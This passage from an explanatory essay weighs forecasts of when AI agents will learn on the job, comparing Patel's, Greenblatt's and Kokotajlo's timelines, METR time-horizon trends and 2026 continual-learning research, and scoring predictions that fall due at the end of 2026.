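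A larger context window might also let agents learn on the job. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says optimists suggest that the six months of experience an employee needs to become useful might fit in the window. He estimates that an employee hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, or about two million in six months of full-time work. The largest windows could hold a good part of that. But an agent produces far more text than it receives from colleagues. If a task of an hour and a half takes a million tokens, as Ord guesses, two such tasks would fill a two-million-token window.

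Patel's deeper objection is that people compress what they learn at work instead of keeping a growing transcript of everything that happens. He thinks the compression itself helps them apply what they learned to new situations. A model with a perfect record of six months might therefore recall every incident without having learned the general lesson. The experiments that compared full histories with notes give some support to both sides, because details helped with the same database and general advice helped with a new engineering problem.

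Greenblatt's median date for when AI begins to change the world very rapidly is about 2032, roughly the same as Patel's, but he disagrees with Patel about what limits agents. He wrote in June 2025 that for most useful tasks, the problem was something other than a lack of learning on the job. In software engineering, he thought agents couldn't match a person who had three hours, mainly because they got confused or were bad at acting as agents. He also expected AI companies to fully automate their research before any model learned from as few examples as the best people do.

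Events since then support the first part of his argument. GPT-5 passed three hours on METR's tasks within two months, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the following February, although neither model's weights changed on the job. But METR's tasks are largely self-contained and leave out the company-specific knowledge that Patel considers most important, so progress on them can't show that such knowledge doesn't matter.

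Companies' slow adoption of AI could help decide between these views. Patel argued that big companies were holding back because the models couldn't provide humanlike labour, not because their managers were cautious. Mowshowitz's early November update includes several reports that suggest otherwise. The economist Samuel Hammond estimates that only about half of the 500 largest American companies have adopted AI, with very low spending. Dean Ball of OpenAI still meets very large companies that use no coding agents, and a European logistics company blamed its German works councils. Companies that have never tried agents can't have given up on them because they failed to learn. But low spending by companies that have tried agents is what Patel would predict.

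### Kokotajlo's shorter timeline

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Replying to Patel in 2025, he largely agreed with him about when an agent would be able to do the taxes. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job by the end of 2028, about four years earlier than Patel's estimate. He expected AI to be doing much of the research by then, so an invention that otherwise seemed likely in 2032 would arrive later in the same year as the first superhuman programmer.

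The gap between their dates therefore depends entirely on the feedback loop. If s stays below d, or limited computing power holds research back, Kokotajlo has no reason to expect learning on the job any earlier than Patel does. If the loop is strong, the main obstacle Patel sees could disappear quickly, because agents could invent a method for learning on the job without being able to do it themselves. AI research suits agents better than most jobs because much of it consists of code and measurable results.

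Kokotajlo also relied on the trend in time horizons. He thought moving from week-long tasks to month-long ones would take less than a year. In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project expected horizons to double every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, going from a 40-hour week to a working month of 167 hours would take about nine months, which fits his claim. At METR's rate for the whole period since 2019, it would take 13 months.

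The forecast date for month-long tasks is just as sensitive to the assumed doubling time. If we start from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026, the horizon reaches a working month in January 2027 with METR's fastest doubling time, in mid-2027 with the AI Futures Project's, and in early 2028 with the slowest. Each date assumes that the trend on short, checkable tasks also holds for tasks that METR cannot test. An agent with a one-month horizon would still fail half of month-long tasks.

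### The predictions that have come due

Most of the dated predictions are still open, but two fall due at the end of 2026.

| Prediction | Made | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Bricken: agents that use computers reliably and can do a person's taxes by the end of 2026 | 2025 | Rapid growth in shopping by agents, but no good evidence on taxes |
| Douglas: continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | by January 2026 | Partial methods in use, and researchers still treat the problem as open |
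| AI 2027: crude, frequent retraining on work data in early 2027 | 2025 | Cursor already does this for one coding model |
| Patel: even odds on taxes by 2028 and learning on the job by 2032 | 2025 | Not yet due |
| Kokotajlo: even odds on learning on the job by the end of 2028 | 2025 | Not yet due |

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, made the first prediction. They imagined telling an agent to do your taxes. It would search your email and orders, ask people for invoices, check doubtful expenses with you and submit the form. In 2026 Patel was still asking why progress on computer use had been so slow. By late November, according to Mowshowitz, shopping through agents had grown 80-fold in three months because ordinary customers had started finding it useful. That growth started from a tiny base, and buying something is much easier than filing a tax return. Douglas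 and Bricken seem to have been right about the direction but somewhat early in their timing, though someone may still test an agent on a full return before the year ends.

Douglas's prediction about continual learning is harder to judge because people can disagree about what counts as satisfying. Amodei was also optimistic, and had said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Google was also publishing promising research. Its Titans design, from December 2024, runs a small memory network beside the main model. The small network adjusts its weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model's weights stay fixed. A later Google method, Nested Learning, has layers that change at different speeds, so fast layers can learn new information while slow ones preserve what the model already knows.

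The researchers built a model called HOPE this way, and it outperformed standard designs on several tests. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests measured whether it forgot less, not whether it could learn a new skill at work. Ali Behrouz, who led the research, doubted it was enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that it was no breakthrough, because people still had to prepare the data and decide which parts of the model to update. Karpathy thought the field needed another three to five major papers.

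Douglas was largely right if a satisfying solution means an agent that remembers its work and does somewhat better as a result. Agents with saved histories captured about a quarter of the available improvement on *Continual Learning Bench*, and Composer's weights change several times a day. But the evidence from 2026 suggests he was wrong if the solution must match an employee's ability to keep getting better at a particular job. Practice often stopped helping agents after the first task or two, and in August Patel still thought no set of notes could replace learning on the job.

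AI 2027 predicted the form of the first solution more accurately than its timing. In its scenario, crude retraining on real work begins in early 2027, and a better method replaces it mid-year. Cursor described a five-hour retraining cycle for its Composer model in March 2026, well ahead of that schedule. But Composer learns only programming, from the reactions of all its users, whereas the system in the scenario learns many jobs.

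The open forecasts also assume that developers will keep building more capable models as fast as they can. Observer reports that in September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, writing that progress would still "seem fast". Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz infers from the October filing that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. If the companies agreed to slow down, horizons would lengthen more slowly for a reason unrelated to how well agents learn, and a forecaster who had predicted a later date would look right by accident.
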